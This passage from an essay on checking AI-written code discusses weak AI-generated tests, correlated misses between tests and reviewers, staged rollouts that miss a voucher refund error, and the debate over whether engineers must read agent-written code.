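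The researchers had chosen hard-to-detect faults, so tests should catch more in ordinary work. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that AI-written test suites missed most faults, catching at most about 30% even with an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

Writing the tests first, in a separate conversation, is therefore an improvement that takes little effort, but it won't add a voucher rule that is missing from the request. A different model might guess differently about vouchers, which could alert someone to the gap, but it could also make the same guess.

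AI reviewers may complement each other by catching different problems. *Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four. The essay cites this as a reason to use different tools together, but tools that raised many false alarms would also rarely agree. To show that the tools complement each other, the engineer would need to know which comments were right.

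### When checks share a mistake

Suppose that automated tests miss 30% of faults and reviewers miss 51%, the share of incorrect assertions that programmers failed to recognise in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, the share of faults that gets past both is

0.30 × 0.51 = 0.153, or 15.3%

Now suppose that one misunderstanding makes both miss the same 20% of faults. For example, the agent's summary might state the wrong voucher rule, and both the tests and the reviewer might rely on it. The overall miss rates stay at 30% and 51%, so among the other 80% of faults, the tests miss 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5% and the reviewers miss 0.31 ÷ 0.80 = 38.75%. If those misses are unrelated, the total is

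0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.3875 = 0.239, or 23.9%

Of 1,000 faults, 239 get through instead of 153, even though each check is as good as before. A team that knew only the two miss rates would underestimate its escaped defects by more than a third.

Adding a third check may not help much. If it catches half of the other faults but relies on the same wrong summary, the share that gets through falls only from 23.9% to 21.9%. A check that caught half of the shared faults and none of the others would reduce it to 13.9%. For example, someone could compare the refund rules with what the finance staff say, without using the summary.

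### Gradual release and quick reversal

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes how one very large company puts changes through automated tests and review, then releases them to a small share of users first. The company used to block all changes during major sales periods, but now manages the risk of each change separately. The paper doesn't measure how many faults the gradual releases catch.

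Staged rollouts work well for catching crashes and slow pages, which show up quickly in monitoring. A wrong refund is harder to notice. Suppose a shop's new refund feature overpays by $20 whenever a voucher is involved. The shop releases it to 5% of its customers, who request 200 refunds, and one in 50 refunds involves a voucher. There is a 98% chance of at least one overpayment, but no error message appears and a customer who receives extra cash may not complain. About four overpayments of $20 are also too small to stand out from the normal variation in the daily total.

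The gradual release still limits the damage. If the error would have cost $20,000 by the time the accountant found it, releasing the feature to only 5% of customers would reduce the loss to about $1,000. But the accountant checks monthly, so the trial would have to last a month, and a team in a hurry will probably end it after a day without visible problems. By the time the accountant finds the error, the change may also be hard to reverse, as Microsoft found with the July defect behind its November outage.

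### Whether anyone has to read the code

Good enough tests and gradual release might remove the need to read AI-written code. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, took this position in a July 2026 post quoted by Seemann. He said his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because he would lose their productivity if he did. He relied instead on many kinds of tests and quality measures, which gave him very high confidence in the result. According to Seemann, Martin has since backed away from using that setup.

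Martin's method is best at catching code that doesn't do what its tests require. One of his tools, mutation testing, makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks that at least one test then fails. But if the tests require a $50 cash refund for the coat, they can pass every mutation check while enforcing the wrong rule. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) warns that people easily mistake passing tests for proof, and concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person. Martin's method also includes tests written as plain-language scenarios, and a finance manager reading those might notice that none mentions vouchers.

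Seemann at first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then conceded that reading had never guaranteed it either. He bases his confidence in software on predictions that a test could prove wrong. He sees no fundamental barrier to a process run entirely by AI, which would only have to do better than the human one. But he says the most common mistake in writing tests first is leaving out a test, which is how the voucher error would survive. Doing better than the human process is a reasonable standard, but a team could apply it only by counting the faults that escape under each process, including those that cause no visible failure.

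Charity Majors, whose company Honeycomb sells tools for monitoring software, argues in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (Majors, 2026) that code has become easy to produce and discard, and that engineers have always relied too much on reading it and too little on observing the running system. She says she does not want people to abandon code review. The voucher error is detectable in production because the shop pays out more cash on an order than it received. But someone has to think of comparing the two amounts, and by then at least one customer has had the wrong refund.

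In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) makes the strongest case for reading AI-written code. "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand," he writes. He exempts personal programs, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results someone can check, and AI used as a weapon. For everything else, he argues that the effort should depend on how much damage a failure could do and how quickly the team would notice. Many developers would struggle to meet this standard. In a survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand.

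Reading the code can help catch a faulty specification. The request may not mention vouchers, but the code still has to handle them somehow. A reader who sees that it refunds vouchers in cash can ask whether the shop wants that, while a test based on the request may not cover this case. But a reader can also understand every line and never ask, because they assume the shop refunds vouchers in cash.

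The four positions are closer than they sound, since none defends releasing code without any check and Ewerlöf agrees that some code can go unread. To catch specification faults, the person checking most needs to know what the shop wants. *Agentic Code Review* suggests having the agent record what it was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. A finance manager could check ten such decisions in a few minutes without reading any code. The record will leave out any guess that the agent didn't treat as a decision, so it is still worth having someone who knows the rules read the code for payments and permissions.
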